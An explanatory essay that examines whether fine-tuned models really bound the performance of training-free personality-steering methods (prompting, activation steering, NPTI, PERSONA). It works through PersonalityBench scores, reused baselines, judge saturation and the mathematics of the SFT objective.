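# Fine-tuning as the upper bound for training-free control of language model behaviour

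## What does it mean to call fine-tuning an upper bound?

Two language models with the same knowledge can differ a good deal in manner, such as how blunt or flattering they are. Developers can change a model's manner by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train it on example responses in the style they want. They can also change it without training, by putting an instruction into the model's input or adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. This takes less computation, and a researcher who proposes a new training-free method will want to show that it works nearly as well as fine-tuning. A common approach is to fine-tune a copy of the same model for the same trait, label its scores "upper bound" in the results table, and judge the training-free methods by how close they come to those scores.

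Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include a table of this kind in *PERSONA*. It compares seven ways of giving a model a personality. Bold type and underlining mark the best and second-best scores among the six methods they class as training-free. The fine-tuned model, in the last column, is left out of this ranking, with a note in the caption that it "serves as upper bound". Their own method averages 9.60 against 9.61 for the fine-tuned model, which they describe as nearly matching the bound. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, had already called their fine-tuned baseline "the upper limit of our method", and they too underlined the best result among the other methods.

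### How the methods work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, it holds 1,600 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

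A language model's weights are the numbers its layers use to compute, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values those layers produce, which differ with every input. A developer can intervene on the weights, the activations, or the input text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights. It needs a set of prompts with example responses, and it adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token of each example. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which applies SFT to emotions and personality, gives the quantity to minimise, averaged over all the examples:

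L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here c is the prompt, xₜ is the token at position t of the example response, and p is the probability that the model currently gives it. The training program decides which way to move each weight by computing a gradient, which measures how much L would change if that weight changed slightly. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, L is the same loss as in a model's original training, except that the prompt's tokens do not count towards it, so the model learns to produce the responses and not the prompts.

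*Psychological Steering in LLMs* removed instructions such as "Pretend that you are angry" before training, so that the model would learn the style without the cue. It set the strength of the effect by the number of training steps. The strength of fine-tuning is therefore adjustable, as it is in training-free control, and a fine-tuned score applies only to the number of steps used.

All three of these personality papers use a light form of SFT, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and train a small addition to it:

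W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and the dimension they share is the rank. Deng et al. and Feng et al. both chose rank 8. At that rank, B and A have 65,536 entries between them, compared with about 16.8 million in a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. LoRA can be a strong baseline despite its small size. In experiments reported in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, it did as well as training all the weights on small and medium-sized instruction data sets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the small matrices could hold.

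Prompting changes the model's input text and leaves its weights unchanged. The instruction usually goes into the system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation and the user does not see. The instruction can be very short. One of Deng and colleagues' baselines only tells the model that it is an "extraverted" or "introverted" person, while another, called P², gives it a detailed description of such a person, written by ChatGPT.

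Activation steering works on the residual stream. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a version that they called activation addition, and most later versions follow the same recipe:

1. Write contrastive prompts, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite. Turner and colleagues could make do with a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate".
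2. Run the model on both sides and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
3. Average the recorded activations on each side, if there are several, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector v.
4. When the model answers a new request, multiply v by a number α, the steering coefficient, and add the result to the residual stream h at that layer.

In symbols, the last step is:

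h ← h + αv

The subtraction is meant to remove what the two sides have in common (grammar, topic, the fact of being a prompt at all) and leave the difference in the trait. In a toy model with only two numbers per token, if warm responses average (3, 1) and cold ones average (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and a coefficient of 1.5 adds (3, 0) to the residual stream. A negative coefficient pushes the other way. Given the opening "I hate you because", Turner and colleagues' unmodified model produced an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it produced a declaration of love.

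A single pair gives a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore averages over hundreds of pairs. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) gives a formula for this average, using activations at the last token of each prompt. Persona vectors, a method from 2025, automated the process. A developer supplies only a trait's name and description, and another language model writes the contrastive system prompts. The target model then answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector is computed from activations averaged over its responses rather than the prompts. Feng and colleagues adopted this method with five pairs of system prompts and forty questions per trait, using half the questions to extract the vector and half to check it.

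Researchers choose the layer and the coefficient by trial and error. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports steering at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, near the middle of the model. Turner and colleagues typically kept the coefficient below 15, while Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that Llama 3.3 70B produced gibberish when the coefficient went above 0.4 or below −0.4. The coefficient multiplies vectors of different lengths in different models, so a value from one study means little in another.

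### What each method needs

| | Example data | Gradients | Access | Extra work per request | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | Responses that show the trait | Yes | Weights | None, once BA is part of the weights | Subtract BA |
| Prompting | None beyond the instruction | No | Text input | The model reads the added tokens | Delete the instruction |
| Activation steering | Contrastive prompts, often with the model's own responses to them | No | Activations | One vector addition per token at each steered layer | Set α to 0 |

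Prompting is the only one of these methods available through an ordinary chat window. Steering requires a copy of the model or an operator who gives access to its internals. Each request can also take more computation than the table indicates. For example, one version of Feng and colleagues' method runs the model an extra time before every reply to choose the coefficients.

Lambert says the main benefit of steering is that a single set of weights could serve many users with different personalities, but LoRA offers much of this benefit too. Hu and colleagues cut the stored size of a customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, on top of one shared copy of the original. Thinking Machines notes that current server software can keep many such additions in memory and use them in the same batch of requests. Steering's main saving seems to be that it avoids collecting example responses and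 training on them.

Frising and Balcells place the methods on a scale where the more robust ones also take more resources. Prompting is at the low end, training is at the high end, and they hope steering falls somewhere between. Their results only partly support this. Their steering vectors, which they fitted by regression instead of subtraction, reliably shifted the model's choices when it had to pick from a list of statements, but had limited influence on free text.

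### How researchers score a trait

Comparing these methods on personality requires a list of traits and a way to measure them. The usual list is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists identified these traits using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which questionnaire answers tend to vary together. Each trait runs between two poles. For example, Feng and colleagues label the poles of openness "inventive" and "consistent", and those of neuroticism "nervous" and "calm".

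People usually get their Big Five scores from a questionnaire. Deng and colleagues worried that multiple-choice items give misleading results with language models, so they built PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situations per trait and requires written answers. In one example, a friend asks to borrow money that you had set aside for a professional course or a holiday. The model writes what it would do, and an LLM judge (a second language model working from a written rubric, here ChatGPT) gives the response a trait score from 1 to 5 for how strongly it shows the trait. Each method has to produce both poles of a trait, and the published figure is the sum of the two average scores, so the highest possible result is 10. Feng and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 instead when they tested their "nervous" vector, and the score rose from 13.0 without steering to 96.8 at a coefficient of 2.

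A trait score measures only how strongly a text shows the trait. A caricature of an anxious person can get full marks, and in principle so can a page of anxious nonsense. Researchers therefore ask the judge for a separate coherence or fluency score, which measures whether the text reads properly regardless of the trait. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses both scores to select example responses for its steering methods. It discards responses that show none of the target attribute and, in most cases, those with a coherence score below 0.5.

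Higher trait scores tend to come with lower fluency scores. Deng and colleagues' own method raises the activity of individual units inside the model. On agreeableness, they found that raising it more increased the trait score but reduced fluency. They chose the strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping fluency at about the level of prompting. This rule is sensible, but a different fluency requirement would have changed the reported score.

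### The share of the gap closed

"Close to the upper bound" is vague until one says where the unmodified model started. If it already scored 9.5 out of 10, then a method that reaches 9.6 has done very little. The share of the gap closed takes the starting point into account:

share = (method − unmodified) / (fine-tuned − unmodified)

In an invented example, a judge rates humour from 0 to 100. The unmodified model scores 40, the fine-tuned model 80 and a steered model 70. Steering has closed 30 of the 40 points, or 75% of the gap. If a good prompt scores 84, its share is 44/40, or 110%, because the calculation does not cap the share at 100%.

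Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the same ratio for a different problem and called it "performance gap recovered". They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 1 meant matching a "ceiling", the strong model fine-tuned on correct labels. They expected results to usually fall between the two, but some exceed the ceiling. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a mathematics model's ceiling was 19.6% accuracy and the weak model's score was 11.4%, but one training procedure reached 21.8%, a recovery of almost 127%. This example concerns skill rather than manner, and the method involved training, but it shows that another method can beat a score called a ceiling.

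The ratio becomes unstable when the unmodified and fine-tuned scores are close. If those scores are 78 and 80 in the humour example, a method that scores 82 has closed 200% of the gap, and one that scores 77 has closed minus 50%. A few points of noise in the judge's scores would be enough to cause that difference. The ratio also requires a score for the unmodified model, which the PersonalityBench tables of Deng and Feng and their colleagues do not include. Those tables show how far each method falls short of fine-tuning, but not how far it moved the model.

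### Three meanings of "upper bound"

In mathematics, an upper bound is a value that nothing in a set exceeds. PersonalityBench scores have an upper bound of 10, because the judge can give at most 5 for each pole. To call the fine-tuned model's 9.61 an upper bound in this sense, someone would have to prove that no prompt, vector or weight edit could score higher. A higher score would then point to a mistake in the experiment or the proof.

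A weaker claim is that fine-tuning is the strongest method known. Feng and colleagues lean towards this claim when they attribute the bound to "direct gradient optimization". Training adjusts the weights specifically for the target behaviour, so one would expect it to perform best. Burns and colleagues had a similar intuition about their ceiling, which was meant to represent everything the strong model knows. This weaker claim rests on the evidence so far. Beating the fine-tuned model with another method would be a notable result and would make that method the new upper bound.

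The label may also mean only that fine-tuning is a convenient reference point, whether or not it performs best. It is familiar, most laboratories can do it, and readers have some idea of the resources it needs. Some papers treat it as one option among several. *What Can We Actually Steer?* compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning across 50 behaviours, and *Psychological Steering in LLMs* describes SFT as one of the standard ways to steer. Turner and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they were interested in lighter interventions. On this reading, it isn't strange for a method to close 110% of the gap, since a method can outperform the reference point.

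The meaning of "upper bound" affects how to interpret a near-tie. If the fine-tuned score is a true limit, a method that comes within a hundredth of a point of it has almost no room to improve. If the score is a reference, the method has roughly matched one training run on one data set at one setting. Both personality papers use wording that fits more than one of these meanings, and both of their tables include some training-free scores on single traits that are higher than the fine-tuned model's.

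## Where did the claim come from, and what do its numbers show?

Among the personality papers, the label goes back to October 2024, when Deng and colleagues called their LoRA baseline the "upper limit" of NPTI (Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction), their method for giving a model a personality by changing the values of individual units inside it. They used the label in passing and didn't argue for it. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues adopted the label and reported the near-tie between PERSONA, their steering method, and SFT (9.60 against 9.61). Two months later, *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the label again and reported 9.59 for a method called IRIS, against the same 9.61 for SFT.

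All three papers use the same test and the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 9.61 in all three tables almost certainly comes from a single measurement in 2024.

### What a PersonalityBench score means

PersonalityBench has two parts. NPTI uses the larger one, which has 180,000 questions (about 36,000 per trait), to find the units it will change. ChatGPT wrote these questions by combining items from a 300-item personality questionnaire with everyday topics such as technology and the arts. The smaller part is the test, whose questions draw on an existing data set about social situations. Deng and colleagues asked five people to check a sample of 400 questions. For every trait, a majority of the five agreed that at least 90% of the questions would draw different answers from people with opposite personalities.

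The published score for a trait is the sum of the average ratings for its two poles, each out of 5. For the low pole, Wei and colleagues subtract the judge's rating from 6, so an answer rated 1 for extraversion scores 5 for introversion.

This rule also determines the score of an unmodified model, which the NPTI and PERSONA tables leave out. An unmodified model gives the same answers whichever pole the researchers are scoring. If the judge rates those answers 4 for extraversion on average, the model scores 4 for the high pole and 6 − 4 = 2 for the low pole. The total is 6 whatever the average rating. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *DPN-LE* on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With their steering method switched off, the model scored 5.99 on average, and between 5.96 and 6.04 on each trait.

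The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 6 to 10. A score of 8.39 is about 60% of the way from an unmodified model's score to the maximum, even though it is 84% of full marks.

### How NPTI finds and changes neurons

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward network in each layer has 14,336 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. NPTI counts a neuron as active on a token if the neuron's value is above zero.

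The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a trait's questions under a description of someone high in the trait, and again under a description of someone low in it.
2. For each neuron, the program records the share of generated tokens on which the neuron was active in each condition.
3. It subtracts the low share from the high share to get a difference, δ. Neurons with δ above 10 percentage points belong to the high pole, and those below −10 points to the low pole. It leaves the rest alone.
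4. To make the model more extraverted, say, the program raises the high-pole neurons while the model answers. It also cuts any positive value of a low-pole neuron to zero. To make the model introverted, it does the reverse.

The formula for raising a neuron's value n is:

n ← n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ), where f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's recorded values, which keeps the amount added in proportion to the neuron's normal range. The strength γ is 1.4 for Llama-3-8B. The weight f lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for neurons that differ more between the poles. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 62% of tokens in extraverted answers and 40% in introverted ones. Then δ is 0.22 and f is about 0.67. If a₉₅ is 0.5, the program adds 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.47, to the neuron's value.

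About 20,000 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons pass the threshold. One of them, neuron 12,975 in layer 15, was mostly positive when the model played an agreeable person and mostly negative when it played a disagreeable one. When Deng and colleagues removed the weight f, trait scores changed little, but fluency fell considerably on most traits.

The SFT baseline used LoRA matrices of rank 8, trained on batches of eight examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, started at 0.0001 and declined during training. At test time the fine-tuned model received a neutral prompt that did not mention personality, so its score reflects only the training.

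### How PERSONA extracts and adds vectors

PERSONA adds a single vector at one layer, whereas NPTI changes thousands of neurons throughout the model. Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors, one for each pole of each trait. For the "consistent" pole of openness, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write system prompts with instructions to use traditional and established methods, paired with prompts with instructions to use novel ones. As is usual, they then averaged the residual stream over the model's answers under each kind of prompt, took the difference, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing.

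The choice of layer made a large difference. In a trial on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a coefficient of 1, the average trait score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 71.4 at layer 20 but below 57 at layers 5, 10, 15 and 25. The "careless" vector scored 84.4 at layer 20 and below 18 at the other four. The comparison with SFT used a different model, and the paper's list of settings for it includes neither the layer nor the coefficient.

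### The scores trait by trait

The table gives PersonalityBench scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for SFT and four of the six training-free methods in the PERSONA paper. The P² prompt gives a detailed description of a person, and the simple prompt uses a single adjective. The last row uses 6 as the unmodified model's score.

| | SFT | PERSONA | NPTI | P² | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.87 | 9.69 | 9.64 | 9.68 | 9.72 |
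| Conscientiousness | 9.23 | 9.26 | 9.25 | 9.24 | 9.24 |
| Extroversion | 9.86 | 9.45 | 9.86 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Neuroticism | 9.42 | 9.79 | 9.92 | 9.54 | 7.18 |
| Openness | 9.66 | 9.81 | 8.50 | 9.21 | 6.31 |
| Average | 9.61 | 9.60 | 9.43 | 9.43 | 8.39 |
| Variance | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Share of the gap closed | 100% | 99.7% | 95% | 95% | 66% |

PERSONA beats SFT on conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, and loses on agreeableness and extroversion. The two methods differ by an average of 0.23 points per trait, but PERSONA's gains (0.55 points in total) and losses (0.59) nearly cancel, so their overall averages differ by only 0.01.

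Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. With about 90 answers per pole, the published variances imply a standard error of roughly 0.05 for the gap between the two averages, so 9.60 and 9.61 are indistinguishable. On single traits, only PERSONA's deficit on extroversion and its lead on neuroticism are large compared with the noise, at three to four standard errors. This rough calculation covers only the variation between answers, and the scores could also shift with another training run or another set of contrastive prompts.

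The 2024 results already contradicted a strict reading of "upper limit". NPTI scored 9.92 on neuroticism against 9.42 for SFT, and even P² scored 9.54. On conscientiousness all four training-free methods in the table are ahead of SFT, though by 0.03 at most. (General reasons why a fine-tuned model can lose are a matter for the next section.)

NPTI's lower average comes entirely from openness. On the other four traits it averages 9.67, compared with about 9.60 for SFT and 9.55 for PERSONA. Feng and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that openness has many facets, such as imagination and curiosity, and that a vector across the whole residual stream captures more of them than a selection of neurons does.

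The table leaves out the two weakest methods in the PERSONA paper. PAS, which adjusts selected attention heads, averaged 6.93, a quarter of the way from the unmodified model's score to SFT's. Activation addition, which like PERSONA adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer, averaged 8.20 in Deng and colleagues' version. The gap between 8.20 and PERSONA's 9.60 suggests that the score depends a lot on how researchers make the vector.

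When Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of Claude to write the contrastive prompts, PERSONA's score fell from 9.60 to 9.28. With the smallest Qwen model they tried, it fell to 8.93. They point out that this still beats activation addition and the simple prompt. But it is well below P², so the near-tie with SFT depends partly on having a strong model write the prompts.

SFT had a lower variance than PERSONA (0.49 against 0.74, adding the variances for the two poles). Feng and colleagues credit PERSONA with "lower variance", which is true compared with either prompt but not with SFT or NPTI.

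### How people ranked the answers

Deng and colleagues also asked five people to rank answers from five methods by how well they expressed the intended trait. There were 200 questions, 20 for each pole. A lower average rank is better:

| | NPTI | P² | SFT | Simple prompt | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 2.27 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.79 | 3.40 |

In the human evaluation, fine-tuning (SFT) came third overall, behind a prompt. It ranked first only on openness, where it scored 2.12 against 2.13 for P² (lower is better). On neuroticism, NPTI did much better than SFT, at 1.85 against 2.60, which matches the LLM judge's result. On agreeableness, the judge gave SFT the highest score of any method, but the human evaluators placed it behind NPTI and both prompts.

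The top three averages are close, and the paper gives no significance test. If the judges had used each rank from 1 to 5 once per question, the five averages would have a mean of 3. The actual mean is 2.63, so the judges must have given some answers the same rank. Any two judges put 65% to 87% of answer pairs in the same order. This is enough agreement to trust that PAS came last, but probably not enough to separate NPTI, P² and SFT. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that NPTI is better than fine-tuning, but better evidence that people saw no clear advantage for fine-tuning. PERSONA did not exist at the time, and Feng and colleagues did not repeat the human ranking with it.

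### Did PERSONA and SFT take the same test?

Six of the seven methods in the PERSONA table also appear in the NPTI table. Each has a mean and a variance for five traits, and all 60 figures, including the SFT column, match across the two tables to two decimal places.

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues state that they evaluated all the training-free methods in a "standardized experimental harness", with the same model, judge, prompts and response length. A fresh evaluation would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure exactly. When Zheng and colleagues reran P² and the simple prompt on the same model, the average for P² fell from 9.43 to 9.35, and the average for the simple prompt rose from 8.39 to 8.69. The simple prompt's openness score rose from 6.31 to 7.42. Reusing published baselines is normal and saves computation, but Zheng and colleagues, who also reused old scores for NPTI and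 PAS, disclosed this in their table.

Most likely, only the PERSONA column was new. In that case, the scores of 9.60 and 9.61 were measured by different teams at different times. Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge, and Feng and colleagues used the earlier team's judge prompt, so the comparison is still informative. But a small change in how the judge was run could easily reverse a difference of 0.01.

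The same appendix splits the scores by pole. The two poles add up to the totals in the main table for PERSONA and NPTI, but not for the simple prompt. Its "nervous" and "calm" scores are both 4.77, which makes 9.54, but the main table gives it 7.18 on neuroticism. Both the 9.54 and the variances match P², so the row is probably mislabelled. There is no row for SFT, so these figures don't show which pole accounts for its lower score on neuroticism.

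The mislabelled row also weakens Feng and colleagues' claim that steering can bring out antagonistic behaviour that is hard to elicit with prompts. PERSONA and the prompt in that row both score 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism.

Wei and colleagues offer a partly independent comparison. Their method, IRIS, builds on NPTI by choosing neurons according to the topic of the question. They tested it on PersonalityBench, where their SFT scores again match those of 2024, and on SPBench, a new set of 90 questions per trait, for which the SFT scores must be new measurements. On SPBench, SFT averaged 9.27, IRIS 9.26, P² 9.10 and NPTI 9.09. IRIS scored higher than SFT on extroversion (9.63 to 9.23) and neuroticism (9.59 to 9.17). A training-free method therefore reached about the same average score as SFT on a second set of questions, although the model and the style of scoring were the same.

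There is less evidence from other models. Deng and colleagues tried NPTI on Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, but their results for those models don't include a fine-tuned version. On Mistral, the simple prompt beat NPTI on agreeableness (8.46 to 7.43) and conscientiousness.

### A nearly exhausted scale

PERSONA's score of 9.60 means an average of 4.80 out of 5 for each pole, so most answers must have received the top rating. If one model's answers show a trait clearly and another's show it even more strongly, both get a 5. A tie near the maximum may therefore mean that two methods are equally good, or that the test is too easy to separate them.

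Conscientiousness may be an example of the second possibility. SFT and the four training-free methods in the table of trait scores all score between 9.23 and 9.26, although they work in very different ways. IRIS scores slightly lower, at 9.09. The close agreement among the other five seems more likely to result from a limit of the questions or the judge than from coincidence.

Feng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a wider scale, from 0 to 100, and the effects varied much more between traits. At a coefficient of 2, the "careless" vector raised its trait score from 2.8 to 96.2, but the score for "solitary" rose only from 30.5 to 62.4, and for "self-interested" from 7.7 to 20.8. The scores for "dependable" and "calm" hardly changed, because the unmodified model already scored above 93 on both.

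The paper attributes the low "self-interested" score to resistance created by safety training. Yet on PersonalityBench it credits PERSONA with overcoming such resistance, because PERSONA scored 4.75 out of 5 on the antagonistic pole. The tests used different models, questions and judges, so both results could be right. Together they suggest that near-perfect control on PersonalityBench does not carry over to every model and test. The 0-to-100 test did not include a fine-tuned model, although a difference between steering and training would have been easier to see there.

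### The authors' checks

Because one language model is marking another, Feng and colleagues checked LLM ratings against those of three experts, who rated 200 steered answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the coefficients. The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratings from both GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that an LLM judge can detect these traits. However, the answers came from a different questionnaire, and GPT-4.1-mini was not the judge on PersonalityBench. The coefficients also ranged from −1 to 2, so some of the answers were very different from each other, and agreement on those does not show that a judge can separate two methods that both average about 4.8.

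Another worry is that a vector for one trait might also change others. The paper describes its vectors as "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly at right angles, so that pushing the model along one would barely move it along another. Some pairs are far from orthogonal. The vectors for "calm" and "dependable", for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.75, or an angle of about 41 degrees. The paper argues that the side effects on behaviour are still small and predictable. With the "outgoing" vector fixed at a coefficient of 1, varying the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2 changed agreeableness by up to 7.4 points out of 100, but extraversion by at most 1.2.

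They also tested "nervous" and "careless", whose vectors have a similarity of 0.60. Steering with "nervous" alone raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. When they added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together, carelessness rose by the sum of the increases each vector produced alone. These tests support the claim that the side effects are predictable, at least for the few combinations tried. Later work has also found that steering one trait can move others.

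Steering might also damage a model's general abilities. Feng and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Accuracy on MMLU changed by no more than one percentage point, and accuracy on TruthfulQA stayed level or rose by up to three points. But they ran these tests with PERSONA-FLOW, the version that sets new coefficients before each reply, and on MMLU it set them close to zero, so the model was hardly steered. The results show that PERSONA-FLOW can barely steer a model when personality is irrelevant, but not how the constant steering that scored 9.60 affects accuracy.

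Estimates of this damage differ widely for NPTI. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Deng and colleagues reported falls of at most 4.1 percentage points from 77.9% accuracy. With the same model and strength, Zheng and colleagues found falls of between 5 and 66 points from 75.4%. Zheng's team was promoting a rival method that changes far fewer neurons, so it had an interest in the result, but a gap this large needs an explanation and neither paper gives one. Neither team tested the fine-tuned model on these problems, so it remains unknown whether NPTI reduces ability more than SFT does.

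NPTI scored 9.86 out of 10 for fluency and SFT scored 9.84, both slightly below the prompts, so NPTI did not achieve its trait scores by producing less fluent text. Feng and colleagues do not report fluency scores for PERSONA on PersonalityBench.

The test of how steering affects safety used harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. The unmodified Qwen model gave an unsafe answer to 25.3% of them. This rose to 29.8% with the "inventive" vector and 29.1% with "careless", and fell to about 21% with "consistent" and "nervous". This test also had no fine-tuned model for comparison.

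The paper's other headline result, a win rate of up to 91%, doesn't measure fine-tuning either. For this result, GPT-4.1-mini compared answers from PERSONA-FLOW with those from the unmodified model across 800 dialogue scenarios. The published judge prompt labels the answers "Steered" and "Non-steered" and puts the steered one first, which may have influenced the choice.

### Running costs

Deng and colleagues timed their methods on a single A800 graphics processor. Fine-tuning took 0.26 seconds per question and NPTI's search for neurons took 0.11, or about 2.6 hours and 1.1 hours over the 36,000 questions in their timing test. Once the model was ready, each answer took 0.08 seconds with fine-tuning and 0.09 with NPTI. NPTI therefore saves a modest amount of time, and it needs a large set of questions to do so.

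PERSONA needs much less data, because twenty questions and five pairs of system prompts are enough to extract a vector. Feng and colleagues give no timing for extraction or for steering with fixed coefficients. They did time PERSONA-FLOW, whose extra pass raised the average time per reply from 11.24 to 11.86 seconds on an A100 processor, an increase of about 5.5%.

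## Does a fine-tuned model have to score highest?

On PersonalityBench, training-free methods beat SFT on several traits. This seems surprising at first, because a steering vector only adds the same numbers to the residual stream at one layer, while training can change any of the model's billions of weights. Some setting of the weights should be able to reproduce any effect the vector has on the model's answers.

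To see what this argument proves, write θ for a complete setting of the weights and J(θ) for the expected trait score. This is the average rating a judge would give if the model answered the test questions a great many times:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a question, y is a response that the model writes with weights θ, r is the judge's rating, and E means the average. Suppose a steered model scores 4.9 out of 5, and some setting of the weights, θ′, gives the same responses with the same probabilities without steering. If the steering adds a constant vector, adding a bias term to the layer would have the same effect. Then J(θ′) is also 4.9, so the maximum of J is at least 4.9.

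That much is correct, but the SFT column of a results table shows J at θ_SFT, the weights where training stopped, rather than the highest value of J. J(θ′) and J(θ_SFT) are both at most the maximum, but the argument does not show which is larger. Calling the SFT score an upper bound would also require showing that SFT finds the weights with the highest J.

### What SFT optimises

SFT minimises L, the negative log-likelihood of the example responses, instead of searching for those weights. L does not include any judge's rating. *Select and Improve* (2026), which studies how training teaches models to reason, compares the two objectives and notes that researchers mainly evaluate models by expected reward, which corresponds to J. The personality papers also report J after training on L.

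Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, worked out how the two are related. Training a model directly to raise J means following the policy gradient:

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y. In words, the model writes a response, the judge rates it, and the training program makes that response more likely in proportion to the rating. Wu and colleagues showed that an SFT step has the same form, but with a different reward:

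r_SFT(x, y) = 1 / π(y | x) if y is the example response, and 0 otherwise

So SFT gives credit only for reproducing the example word for word. Suppose the question is whether you would go to a party where you know nobody, and the example response is "Absolutely, I love meeting people!" If the model writes "Yes, and I'll be first on the dance floor", a judge might give both answers full marks for extraversion, but the model's answer gets no credit under r_SFT. In practice, learning one lively answer usually makes other lively answers more likely, because the same weights produce them all, but L doesn't measure this effect.

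Dividing by π also makes the reward very large for unlikely examples. If the model would write an example only once in 1,000 attempts, the reward for that one match is 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that these large weights make training unstable and cause overfitting to unusual examples. They cancel the division by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 mathematics examples, once with ordinary SFT and once with this modified version. Average accuracy over five tests was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after the modified version. On Olympiad Bench, one of the five, SFT lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while the modified version raised it to 27.1%. These are gains in skill, and a change of manner may be easier to learn, but they show that SFT can stop far below what the same model can reach from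 the same data.

There is a special case in which the label would be right. Suppose the judge only passes or fails a response, scoring 1 or 0, and every example passes. Then

J ≥ 1 − D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of responses is from that of the examples. Minimising L is the same as minimising D, so SFT raises a minimum for J. (Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Qin and Springenberg that treats SFT as a lower bound on reinforcement learning in this way.) If D reached zero, J would be 1, and no method could do better. So SFT gives a true upper bound if every example gets full marks and the model imitates them perfectly. Real fine-tuning on a graded scale needs several assumptions to come close to this.

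### What the label assumes

The training examples have to show the trait at full strength. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) points out that anyone who fine-tunes a model implicitly assumes the examples are at least as good as what the model would already write. Treating the fine-tuned model as an upper bound requires the stronger assumption that they are at least as good as anything another method could make the model write. SFT also cannot favour the best examples. In the notation of *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), ordinary SFT is the special case in which every example has a reward of +1, so a response that a judge would rate 3 counts as much as one rated 5.

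In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a cheerful model and collects demonstrations that a judge rates 4.6 out of 5 on average. A model fine-tuned to imitate them perfectly also scores 4.6, and further training on the same data cannot help because L is already as low as it can go. The unmodified model scores 3.0, and a steering vector raises this to 4.4 at a coefficient of 1 and 4.9 at a coefficient of 2. At the higher coefficient, steering has closed 1.9/1.6, or 119%, of the gap between the unmodified and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning worked as intended, but it aimed only to match the cheerfulness of the demonstrations, and the developer can raise the steering coefficient past that level.

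The coefficient can matter this much in practice. With Feng and colleagues' "outgoing" vector, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85.0 out of 100 at a coefficient of 1 and 97.7 at a coefficient of 2. Choosing the coefficient by trait score, as Deng and colleagues did within their fluency limit, is in effect a small search for a higher J. SFT involves no such search unless someone also tunes its settings by trait score.

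A perfect imitator can sometimes do better than its examples. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which makes the model favour its most likely next tokens, can produce this effect. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations in the invented example score 5 and 40% score 4. A model that sticks to the most typical kind of response might score close to 5. This would narrow the gap with the steered model, but the gain depends on how the developer samples from the model as well as on training.

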